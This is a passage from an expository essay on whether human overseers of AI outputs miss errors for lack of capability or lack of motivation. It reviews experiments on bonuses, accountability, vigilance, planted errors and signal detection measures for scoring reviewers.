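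The person in this model treats all the time lost to an escaped error as her own loss, although Lijo notes that someone else often bears it. If she counts only a tenth of the 600 minutes, her threshold rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and she stops checking any AI that errs in fewer than one draft in ten. Her employer would want her to keep checking until the error rate fell below 0.85%. Between those two rates, she and her employer disagree about whether checking is worthwhile, and this conflict underlies the contracting paradox.

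Overseers may also stop too early because they misjudge the AI. If it errs in 10% of drafts but an overseer believes the figure is 1%, she checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Even after counting the time she saves, the extra errors make the total loss per draft 33.5 minutes greater than if she had known the true rate. Believing that the AI errs ten times as often as it does would add only 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. Finding out the true rate also takes work. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85% requires auditing 352 drafts and finding no errors.

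Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked figures in AI-written briefs against companies' financial filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it switched from checking almost nothing to almost everything close to the rate at which checking broke even under the stated costs. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. It used one AI model and stated the costs of checking and of errors, whereas human overseers get bored and seldom know these costs.

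### Reasons that have little to do with pay

Boredom makes checking harder on the person doing it, even if it takes no longer. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes professionals who used to make judgments themselves and now sign off on an AI's, such as radiologists who review scans the AI has already read. He expects many of them to become passive, and speculates that some may resent the AI and object to its work out of boredom or ill will. If he is right about the objections, counting them would be a poor way to measure how carefully someone checks.

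Too much oversight work can have a similar effect. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which people who did a lot of overseeing reported 12% more mental fatigue. He warns that exhausted people may miss errors and then stop caring whether they miss them. An employer who sees only rapid approvals can't tell whether the overseer is bored or exhausted. A bored radiologist might benefit from reading some scans without the tool, while an exhausted reviewer needs less to review.

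Overseers also get very little feedback on whether checking matters when the AI is usually right. If it errs in 0.1% of cases, someone who approves 500 outputs unread has a 61% chance that all of them were correct. Even if one was wrong, she may never hear about it. A colleague who carefully checks all 500 will probably find nothing either, so both could conclude that the extra work of checking makes no difference. Hallsworth adds that chatbots can make this worse because they hedge and explain themselves, which makes them seem to monitor their own work, although they are often bad at detecting their own errors.

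An overseer who doubts that anyone will act on her objections has less reason to look for errors. Suppose her employer acts on only one objection in five. Her chance of preventing an error by checking then falls to a fifth of what it was, so the pay needed to make checking worthwhile rises fivefold, from $25 to $125 a case at a 10% error rate. Her lack of opportunity to correct errors therefore reduces how often she checks, as well as the effect of her objections.

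Blaming an overseer for errors doesn't make up for her lack of power to stop them. If her employer blames her for every error that gets through, even those she objected to, she can't protect herself by checking. Hallsworth notes that people are more motivated when they feel some control over the outcome, even in dull work, and feel less responsible when they feel they have none. A bonus for catching errors would give her little reason to check unless it also covered objections the employer ignored.

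## Do bonuses and accountability make overseers catch more errors?

The incentive models in the last section predict that people will check more when they are rewarded for it. Researchers can test this by offering a randomly chosen group a reward for accuracy and comparing its results with those of an unrewarded group. If the rewarded group is more accurate, the other group could have done better by trying harder, so effort was part of what limited its accuracy. If the two groups do equally well, people may have lacked the capability to do better, they may already have been trying hard, or the reward may have been too weak to matter.

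It helps to measure effort as well, for example by timing each decision:

| Effort under the reward | Accuracy under the reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Effort was part of the limit |
| Rises | No change | Capability or opportunity was the limit |
| No change | No change | The reward was too weak, or people were already trying hard |

In the last case the trial is no test of capability, because nobody tried harder.

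### Mazes and facts

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people offered a high bonus accepted the AI's mistakes less often than people offered a low one.

In a separate experiment with 76 people, the same team measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation of an AI's answer to a maze. Participants chose repeatedly between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller sum for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each choice to find how much each person would give up. People gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for an explanation highlighted on the maze than for a written one. The stakes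 were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents at most, but people still traded effort against money much as the incentive models assume.

Most people can trace a path through a maze if they are patient, so capability was probably not much of an obstacle. Checking facts takes more than patience. Jain and colleagues repeated part of their fact-checking experiment with new raters, who earned a bonus of an hour's pay if they judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

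On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Raters who saw search results and selected quotes scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did slightly worse with the bonus. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. For unassisted raters, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. The assisted groups with a bonus started a week later than those without one, so other things may have changed in between.

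Unassisted raters with a bonus did do better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, with an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 61% without a bonus (p = .049). They hadn't seen the AI's verdicts, so to them these were simply harder sentences. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the other sentences was about a percentage point lower with the bonus. The bonus may have led people to work harder where effort was most needed, but the result could also be due to chance. Jain and colleagues report four direct comparisons between raters with and without a bonus, and if the bonus had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would have a p-value below .05 about 19% of the time.

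The bonus seems to have slowed raters down by a similar amount in every condition, so it was probably strong enough to change their behaviour. If slower raters were hardly more accurate, capability or opportunity was the main limit. However, the bonus rule favoured people who rated few sentences. Someone who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of reaching 80% accuracy on six sentences but only a 12% chance on 25, which is about how many an unassisted rater completed in an hour in the first round. Raters who realised this had a reason to slow down even if they were not taking more care.

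The trial also suggests that the AI's reasoning misled people because it convinced them, more than because following it saved effort. With the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than unassisted raters did. If they had followed the AI mainly to save effort, the chance to earn an extra hour's pay should have made some difference.

### A bonus for the top tenth

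*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial with 2,784 online workers and hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored people on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Everyone received £1.95, and half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75.

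Offering a reward for reaching the top 10% had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on the number of errors people missed. The trial was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between two other groups, so a small sample can't be the reason. The reward was probably too weak. Someone with an average chance of winning it could expect to earn 7.5 pence from it, about 4% of the basic pay, and someone who doubted her ability could expect even less.

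Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but they also suggest that participants were already doing their best. Some participants wrote that they cared about the task, and many spent longer on it than the researchers had expected. This explanation is less convincing given that the half who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures rejected fewer figures than the others did. Having to type a number would hardly deter people who were already making a full effort. However, this group also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The extra typing seems to have raised the amount of evidence they needed before flagging a figure (their response criterion) more than it changed their ability to tell wrong figures from right ones (their sensitivity).

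For some errors, capability was clearly a limit. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A larger bonus might have led more people to read the rules, but it would not have helped those who had read and misunderstood them. Attitudes towards AI mattered more than the bonus. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it.

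### Paying people to think for themselves

A reward can change what people do without improving the result. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. A correct answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and she would be right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, accepting the AI's answer pays at least as well whenever

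$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns her 6 pence, a wrong one costs her nothing, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer is worth 1.2 pence to her. The last term is then 0.2, so she does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 65% of the time even if she would be right 80% of the time. A bonus of λ/*P*<sub>H</sub>, here 1.5 pence, for each correct answer she works out herself would offset the effort, so she would do best to choose whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

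Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses of this kind on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 under any scheme, so the trial compared what the money rewarded, not the amount.

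| Scheme | Pay per correct answer | Bonus for solving it oneself | AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p where the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

With either bonus, people accepted far fewer of the AI's answers, but accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that some people chose to solve a picture themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. People chose to solve a picture but gave the AI's answer 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with standard pay. Some of them must have reached the same answer on their own, but several participants wrote that they entered the AI's answer for the money.

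Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain under the targeted bonus is highly significant, but this is doubtful. The gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small normally gives a *t* statistic of about 0.5, and about 2 is needed for significance. They report 5.04, which would require more than 6,000 people per group. Their analysis gave more weight to participants whose scores were more precise, and the test may have counted those weights as extra people. On pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. That would be a valuable gain, but by the same calculation it isn't significant either. The share of AI answers that people accepted fell so much that this problem doesn't change the conclusion that it fell.

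An employer who pays overseers for signs of independent checking, such as opening a file or choosing to redo a task, could run into the same problem, because overseers can produce those signs without checking anything.

### Making people answer for their work

An employer can also make overseers accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their work. The main experiments on this come from aviation research that predates today's AI, and they used simpler automated aids that prompt a person when something needs attention.

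These aids are well suited to testing effort, as an experiment without any accountability shows. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map in a simulated flight. Half of them had an aid that signaled when to act, but it failed to signal 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of those six events, while students without it missed 3%. Lack of capability can't explain the gap, because both groups had the same gauges to read. Exaggerated trust can't explain it either, because the students with the aid thought it signaled 81% of events when it signaled 94%. They also believed they were trying as hard as the others. When the aid gave a false instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they knew the gauges were always right.

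Accountability could help people in this position because they could do better by paying attention. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and linked the benefit to whether participants saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that accountability improved performance in an experiment published in 2000, according to Wilkins's thesis at Arizona State University.

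A study using airline-style cockpits had a less encouraging result. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which relying on the automation could lead to errors. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Only a later, unplanned analysis found a difference: pilots who said they had internalised a sense of accountability did better.

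The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more conscientious, so the unplanned analysis doesn't show that feeling accountable made them perform better. It does suggest why announcing accountability might do little for professionals. Those who already feel responsible have little to gain from the announcement, and the others may not feel more responsible after hearing it. Students in an experiment for course credit start with much less at stake, so telling them they will have to answer for their work has more effect.

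### Why rewards may buy quantity

Employers may find it easier to buy more work than better work. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples with 212,468 people. They wanted to know how well performance can be predicted from intrinsic motivation, which is the wish to do a task for its own sake. They then combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives in a single regression:

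| Type of performance | Weight of intrinsic motivation | Weight of financial incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | .24 | .33 |
| Quality | .35 | .06 |
| Both together | .29 | .29 |

Each weight shows how strongly one factor predicts performance when the other is held constant. Cerasoli and colleagues argue that quantity depends mostly on persistence at fairly simple tasks, such as assembling boxes. Quality takes more skill and personal investment, which people give more readily to work they enjoy. For an overseer, quantity is the number of outputs reviewed and quality is the share of faults caught. Paying overseers for each review will therefore probably increase the number of reviews, but may lower their quality.

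Money may still improve quality despite the .06, as it evidently did in the maze experiment. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort leads to better work. The two columns of weights also come from different sets of studies, and 125 of the 183 samples on intrinsic motivation come from education. People may also enjoy a task because they are good at it, so part of the link may run from performance to motivation.

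Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance (.30) than when the connection was loose (.45), though the .45 comes from only eight samples. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, people with direct incentives also tended to report less intrinsic motivation. A bonus for each error caught is a very direct incentive, so it might weaken an overseer's interest in the work. But the comparison is between different studies, and organisations may use direct incentives mainly for dull tasks.

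Intrinsic motivation may be scarce in oversight. Beck's and Holstein's teams both cite research in which working with AI improved people's results but reduced their intrinsic motivation. Jain and colleagues tried to increase their raters' intrinsic motivation by telling them how false information from an AI could lead to unsafe decisions. They told every group this, so we can't know whether it worked, but if it did, the bonus had less room to increase motivation further.

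### Small sums, short tasks and frequent errors

Researchers seldom explain why they chose a particular reward. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on online workers who made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 used bonuses, usually without giving a reason for the amount. Only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how the researchers explained the pay to participants. A bonus that people don't understand, or don't expect to win, can fail for reasons unrelated to their capability. So the failure of a £0.75 bonus is weak evidence about bonuses in general.

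The high error rates in these trials are an even bigger problem. Of the seven figures that counted in Beck's trial, 57% were wrong, and Jain's AI was wrong on about 40% of the low-confidence sentences. When errors are that common, people who want to do a decent job have good reason to look for them even without a bonus. By the formula in the last section, an overseer whose AI errs once in 1,000 cases would need about 570 times as much per case as Beck's participants. So bonuses may have failed in these trials because people were already checking, and may still be necessary where errors are rare.

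The tasks were also short. Holstein's participants worked under time pressure for five minutes and Beck's checked ten tables, so neither group had much time to get bored. But Beck's participants did speed up, from 71 seconds a table on the first three to 48 seconds on the rest, which could be due to either practice or falling effort.

Apart from the pilots, the participants were students or online workers. A bonus might make little difference to a radiologist, who already has a licence and a reputation to lose. A reviewer who is paid by volume and never hears about missed errors has much less reason to be careful, and might respond to a well-designed reward more strongly than these participants did.

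## Can capability and motivation be separated and measured in oversight staff?

A bonus trial can show that a group of overseers would catch more errors if they tried harder. But a hospital with ten radiologists needs to know whether those ten miss bleeds because they can't recognise them or because they don't look closely. That requires separate measures of capability and motivation, which are hard to get because the two influence each other and nearly every score reflects both.

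### How the two get mixed up

People try harder at tasks they expect to do well, an expectation psychologists call self-efficacy. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Work Effort*, pooled 171 samples and found a correlation of .40 between self-efficacy and effort. An overseer who doubts that she could recognise a faulty output has less reason to search for one, so a lack of capability can look like a lack of motivation. Motivation can also affect capability. After a year, a radiologist who reads every scan carefully has had more practice than a colleague who skims, and is probably the better reader.

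How much measures of capability and motivation overlap seems to depend on how closely they relate to the task. The 2018 meta-analysis of ability and motivation, which used general tests of cognitive ability, found a correlation of only .07. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) found a correlation of .44 in a study of business students' teamwork. It measured ability with tests of task-relevant knowledge and skills, and motivation with interviews about students' past decisions and what they would do in likely future situations. Answers to such questions partly reflect knowledge, because someone who knows little about a task may not realise which choice is best. Only 79 students gave interviews, so the .44 is imprecise. But an employer would also want measures tied to oversight work, so the overlap would probably be closer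 to .44 than to .07.

Every capability test also measures effort. Thorndike, a pioneer of intelligence testing, admitted that "we rarely know the relation of any person's effort to his maximum possible effort". *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments that offered randomly chosen participants a material reward for doing well on an intelligence test. Across 46 samples with 2,008 participants, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. Without the three most extreme samples, the gain was 0.51 standard deviations. Small rewards raised scores by 0.16, medium ones by 0.58 and large ones by 1.63.

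The size of the gain is uncertain because results varied widely between samples. Most of the variation in Duckworth's data came from samples with below-average scores, where rewards added 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in samples with above-average scores. In later experiments, Bates and Gignac (2022) found that paying healthy adults had a much smaller effect. Duckworth and colleagues conclude that a high score requires both high intelligence and high motivation, but a low score can result from a lack of either. A hospital that tests its radiologists on scans with known bleeds can therefore trust a high score more than a low one.

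The same researchers had observers watch 15 minutes of video of each of 251 boys taking an intelligence test and rate how hard he tried. The boys' scores explained 5.0% of the variance in whether they had jobs as adults. After the researchers removed the part of the scores that reflected the traits behind trying hard, the figure fell to 1.6%. The figure for school performance fell proportionally less, from 40.1% to 31.0%. A test can therefore predict success at work partly because it captures people's willingness to try at a dull task. This may not matter to an employer who only wants to hire good overseers, but one deciding whether to train or motivate them can be badly misled.

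### When attention fades

Capability is particularly hard to tell from motivation when overseers monitor a system for a long time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists have since found this decline in many monitoring tasks but disagree about its cause.

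According to the depletion explanation, sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it, so late misses would reflect a limit of capability. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend this view in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. People rate monitoring as demanding and stressful, although it looks easy. Their performance also tends to decline more when the task puts more load on memory or events come faster, as one would expect if harder work drained the resource sooner.

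The disengagement explanation is that people's minds wander because the task is dull and seldom rewards attention, so late misses would be a failure of motivation. Mackworth found that a telephone message halfway through the task, asking the watcher to do better, restored performance for a while. The message should not have helped if the watcher had simply run out of a mental resource.

Experiments with money support both sides. Esterman and colleagues found that small rewards throughout an attention task improved people's overall performance but did not stop it declining. The decline could reflect depletion, but they noted that people paid this way also have less left to gain as the task goes on. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), they kept a large sum at risk until the end, and the decline was smaller.

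In an experiment on office work, effort also recovered when someone was watching. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), had 138 people look up computer prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes. The task was tedious enough that eight others left early. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes, and left. Software recorded what participants did throughout.

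| | Alone, before | Watched | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

After 45 minutes of tiring work, participants could still work harder than they had been working, so exhaustion can't fully explain why their effort had been falling. But they only had to work harder for five minutes, and a person may manage that at the end of a shift without being able to keep it up for the whole shift. Tiredness may also make effort more unpleasant without making it impossible, in which case exhaustion and low motivation partly overlap as explanations.

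For an employer, the relevant capability is what an overseer can sustain for a full shift. If a reward or a supervisor's visit restores the detection rate only briefly, but a 15-minute break restores it for another hour, the shift is probably too long for anyone. If the detection rate stays high whenever something is at stake, giving overseers a reason to pay attention would help more than shortening their shifts.

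Klehe and Anderson's figures also show that an employer who judges effort by output can miss a drop in effort. Participants put less effort into the last part of the session than into the first, but they found slightly more prices per minute because they had learned more efficient ways to search.

### At their best and on an ordinary day

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed in short tests, which the cashiers knew were timed, with their average speed over many shifts, as recorded by the tills. The two were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers in the tests were often not the fastest on an ordinary day. The researchers called speed in the tests maximum performance and speed over ordinary shifts typical performance. People show maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep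 up the effort only briefly. Nearly everyone tries hard under these conditions, so differences between people should mostly reflect capability, whereas typical performance also depends on motivation.

Later studies mostly support this. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .42 between typical and maximum performance, and found that ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance. In the price-search experiment, the correlation between time on task and output fell from .59 before the experimenter returned to .41 while the experimenter watched, and the correlation between knowledge and output rose from .33 to .50. Among Klehe and Latham's students, ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance.

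An employer can estimate effort by comparing how well staff perform when they try their hardest with how well they usually perform. If radiologists find 80% of small bleeds in a test where they do their best and 50% of similar bleeds in their daily work, most of them could do better without any training. In 1947 the psychologist Thomas Ryan defined effort similarly, as the relation between a person's actual rate of performance and their capacity at the time.

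The subtraction works only if nothing else differs between the test and the job. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's later conditions for a fair comparison. Both measures must use the same method, be equally specific, come from the same period and be reliable. They note that few studies had met these conditions. Some tested people at a different time, and others tested a different skill. A hospital would break the conditions if it tested radiologists in a quiet room with no time limit, then compared the results with their work on a busy ward. The gap would include the effects of time pressure and interruptions, which are matters of opportunity.

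An employer also cannot assume that people make a full effort when someone is watching. Participants in the price-search experiment spent 18% of the watched period on other things, and the most diligent still did better than the rest. A maximum-performance test therefore gives a lower limit on capability.

### What tests and questionnaires can add

General ability tests predict job performance poorly. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covered 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 between the two. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings and for samples with a narrow range of ability raised it to .22, still below an influential 1998 estimate of .51. With a correlation of .22, someone who scores in the top half on the test has about a 57% chance of being in the top half at work, compared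 with 50% for someone picked at random.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct such figures. Sackett, Zhang and Lievens (2021) explain that meta-analysts need two pieces of information to work out how much a narrow range of applicants has weakened a correlation. Meta-analysts commonly have only one, so they have to make assumptions about the other.

Tests of job knowledge predict performance better. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, a summary by an American research organisation, gives revised estimates of .40 for job knowledge tests, .33 for work samples and .31 for cognitive ability. A correlation of .40 raises the 57% to about 63%. For an overseer, the natural work sample is a batch of AI outputs with known errors, which also measures capability in the sense used here, provided she tries. However, all these correlations are with overall job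 performance, so they don't show how well a test predicts how well someone detects AI errors, which is a small part of most jobs.

Researchers usually measure effort with questionnaires in which people, or their supervisors, rate their agreement with statements such as "I really exert myself to the fullest". Van Iddekinge and colleagues define effort by its direction (what people work on), intensity (how hard they try) and persistence (how long they keep going). Overall, effort correlated .31 with job performance. The correlation was strongest for measures that covered several of these aspects (.37) and weakest for measures of effort in general (.18).

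Questionnaires are inexpensive, and subjective ratings correlated with performance nearly as well as objective measures did (.28 against .31). But those figures are averages across many jobs, so they are weak evidence about jobs where people misjudge their own attention. In Skitka's experiment, students whose automated aid failed to signal some events missed far more of those events than students without an aid, yet believed they were trying just as hard. An overseer might likewise stop looking without realizing it and honestly report that she always does her best.

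Measures of effort also become less informative over longer periods, correlating .43 with performance on tasks lasting a few hours but only .19 when they covered three months or more. Almost all the evidence compares different people. Only four samples followed the same people as their effort changed, and without one unusual sample the correlation was .08. This may be partly because people learn to get the same results with less effort, as the price searchers did. So if an overseer reports trying harder this month than last, her employer can't conclude that she caught more errors.

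### What logs record

Most review software can record which outputs a person opened and for how long. A record showing that nobody opened an output is strong evidence that nobody inspected it, so the share of outputs opened is an upper limit on the share inspected. The share opened is probably the easiest useful measure of effort to collect.

Time is harder to interpret. In the price-search experiment, software counted participants as off task if they did nothing on screen for more than 30 seconds, because earlier tests had shown that nobody needed longer to scan a page. The same rule would be wrong for a radiologist, who may do nothing on screen while she studies an image. A long viewing time can mean careful reading, slow reading or a phone call. Van Iddekinge and colleagues similarly object to measuring persistence by working hours, because inefficient people have to work longer. Experts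 also need less time, so an employer who required at least 60 seconds per scan would penalise them and teach the others to wait before clicking "approve".

Very short review times are more informative, because nobody can read a 60-line code change in two seconds, however skilled. An employer could measure how fast its best reviewers can work while still catching errors, and treat any much faster review as no inspection. This would miss reviewers who keep each file open long enough but don't pay attention.

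### Planting known errors

An employer can use logs to check whether overseers looked at an AI system's output, but it needs errors it already knows about to test whether they noticed what was wrong. Natural errors are a poor basis for scoring because they are rare and because the employer often never learns of the ones overseers miss. Planted errors solve both problems because the employer chooses how many to plant and knows where they are.

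For years, airports have used X-ray machines that can insert the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The machine then displays a message showing the screener either that the threat she flagged was artificial or that she missed it. The method, called threat image projection, tests screeners during normal work, gives them practice with rare threats, and provides feedback that their job otherwise lacks.

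*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining results over a long period, since each screener sees few artificial threats, and using a large, representative library of images. It also recommends accounting for image difficulty, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag. Two screeners who see different images can get different scores even if their capability and effort are the same.

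Planting errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and the employer plants errors in another 4%, overseers encounter errors five times as often and will probably catch a larger share of them. The team then does better, but the employer will overestimate how well it would do without the planted errors.

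Oversight staff may miss a planted error because of low capability or low effort, and varying the difficulty of the errors helps to distinguish the two. Duckworth and colleagues describe a precedent in which the economist Carmit Segal used a very simple test as a measure of motivation. Test-takers used a key to match words to four-digit numbers, which almost anyone who tries can do. Their scores predicted their later earnings even after controlling for their scores on harder tests.

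In oversight, the equivalent is an error so glaring that anyone who reads the output will notice it. Suppose an overseer catches 50% of glaring errors and 30% of subtle ones. If everyone who looks at a glaring error catches it, she inspects about half of her cases and detects 0.30/0.50, or 60%, of the subtle errors she looks at. A colleague who catches 98% of glaring errors and 30% of subtle ones inspects nearly every case but misses most of the subtle errors in them. The colleague needs training, whereas the first overseer needs a reason to inspect more cases, even though they catch the same share of subtle errors.

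This calculation assumes that overseers either inspect an output properly or not at all. Someone who skims everything would catch the glaring errors and miss the subtle ones, so her low effort would look like low capability. Reading times could help identify her. The method also fails if glaring errors are visible from a summary or a thumbnail, because people would catch them without opening the file.

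### Telling sensitivity from readiness to flag

The share of planted errors that an overseer catches is not enough to judge her, because she could catch all of them by flagging every output. Signal detection theory therefore uses two figures: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and the false alarm rate *F*, which is the share of sound outputs she flags. From these it calculates sensitivity and the response criterion:

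$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.64 for 5%. A *d′* of 0 means the overseer can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A higher *c* means she needs more evidence before she flags an output.

| Overseer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
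|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Ready to flag | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| Cautious, but skips half the cases | 30% | 2.5% | 1.44 | 1.24 |

The overseer who flags readily catches a third more errors than the cautious one because she is more willing to flag outputs, not because she is better at telling faulty ones from sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, she catches 16 and raises 147 false alarms, while her cautious colleague catches 12 and raises 49. Which of them is more useful to the employer depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long a false alarm takes to resolve. To get the cautious overseer to catch more errors, the employer may only have to tell her that it prefers false alarms to missed errors.

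The criterion does not measure motivation. A conscientious person may set it high because she knows errors are rare or false alarms waste her colleagues' time, while someone who wants to avoid blame may set it low. Some workers in Beck's trial apparently raised theirs to avoid extra typing.

The last row of the table shows how low effort can look like low capability. The cautious overseer now approves half of her cases unread and flags none of them, so both of her rates fall by half. The formula assumes that she looked at every case, so it gives her a *d′* of 1.44 instead of 1.90. Another overseer who studied every output but was worse at recognising faults could have the same results. An employer who took *d′* as a measure of capability would send both of them for training, even though the first overseer's score fell because she skipped cases.

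If the software records which files the overseer opened, the employer can calculate the rates for those files alone. Her rates then return to 60% and 5%, and her *d′* to 1.90. Without such records, the number of glaring errors she misses gives a rough idea of how much she skips. The same problem affects research on fading attention, since a fall in *d′* during a long watch may mean that people see less clearly or that they have stopped looking some of the time.

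Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the AI system and the person can each affect sensitivity and the response criterion. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which are harder to score than small bleeds because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. An overseer of a hiring system who judges by a different standard from her employer's will get a low *d′*, even if she applies her own perfectly. Her score would then reflect a disagreement about values, and neither training in error detection nor a bonus would be the right response.

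### Crossing training with rewards

The methods so far measure overseers as they are. To find out what would change them, an employer can run the trial proposed earlier to test the formula, which randomly assigns overseers to receive training, a reward, both or neither. Even a trial too small to show whether the effects of training and the reward multiply may show which helps more.

Random assignment solves many of the problems described above. Conscientious people end up in every group, so their better skills can't be mistaken for an effect of effort. But each treatment may change both skill and effort. A course can make people try harder by raising their confidence or by signalling that the employer cares about errors. People who try harder because of a reward get more practice, so after several months the reward may have improved their skill. The employer should therefore look at the opened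 files and the glaring errors as well as the total number of errors caught. If training raises the share of glaring errors that people catch, it has probably affected how often they look, because recognising those errors takes no skill.

Klehe and Latham complain that nearly all published comparisons of typical and maximum performance lacked a check that the situation had changed people's motivation as intended. In this trial, reading times and the share of files opened could be used to check whether the reward changed motivation.

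### Measuring one team

Consider a team of ten overseers who each review 2,000 outputs a month. The employer plants errors in 1% of these outputs, which is 20 for each person and 200 for the team. Half of the errors are glaring and half are subtle. How far it can trust the results depends mainly on the number of planted errors. If the true hit rate is 60%, chance alone gives these margins:

| Planted errors | 95% margin around a hit rate of 60% | Time for one person | Time for the team |
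|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 1 month | 2 days |
| 50 | ±14 points | 2.5 months | 1 week |
| 100 | ±10 points | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 200 | ±7 points | 10 months | 1 month |
| 400 | ±5 points | 20 months | 2 months |

A usable estimate needs at least about 100 planted errors. Even with 100 planted errors and 1,000 sound outputs, the estimate for one person is rough, with a margin of about ±0.28 around a *d′* of 1.90. If an overseer started skipping half of her cases, the employer would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it from *d′* alone, but might detect it within a day from the log of opened files.

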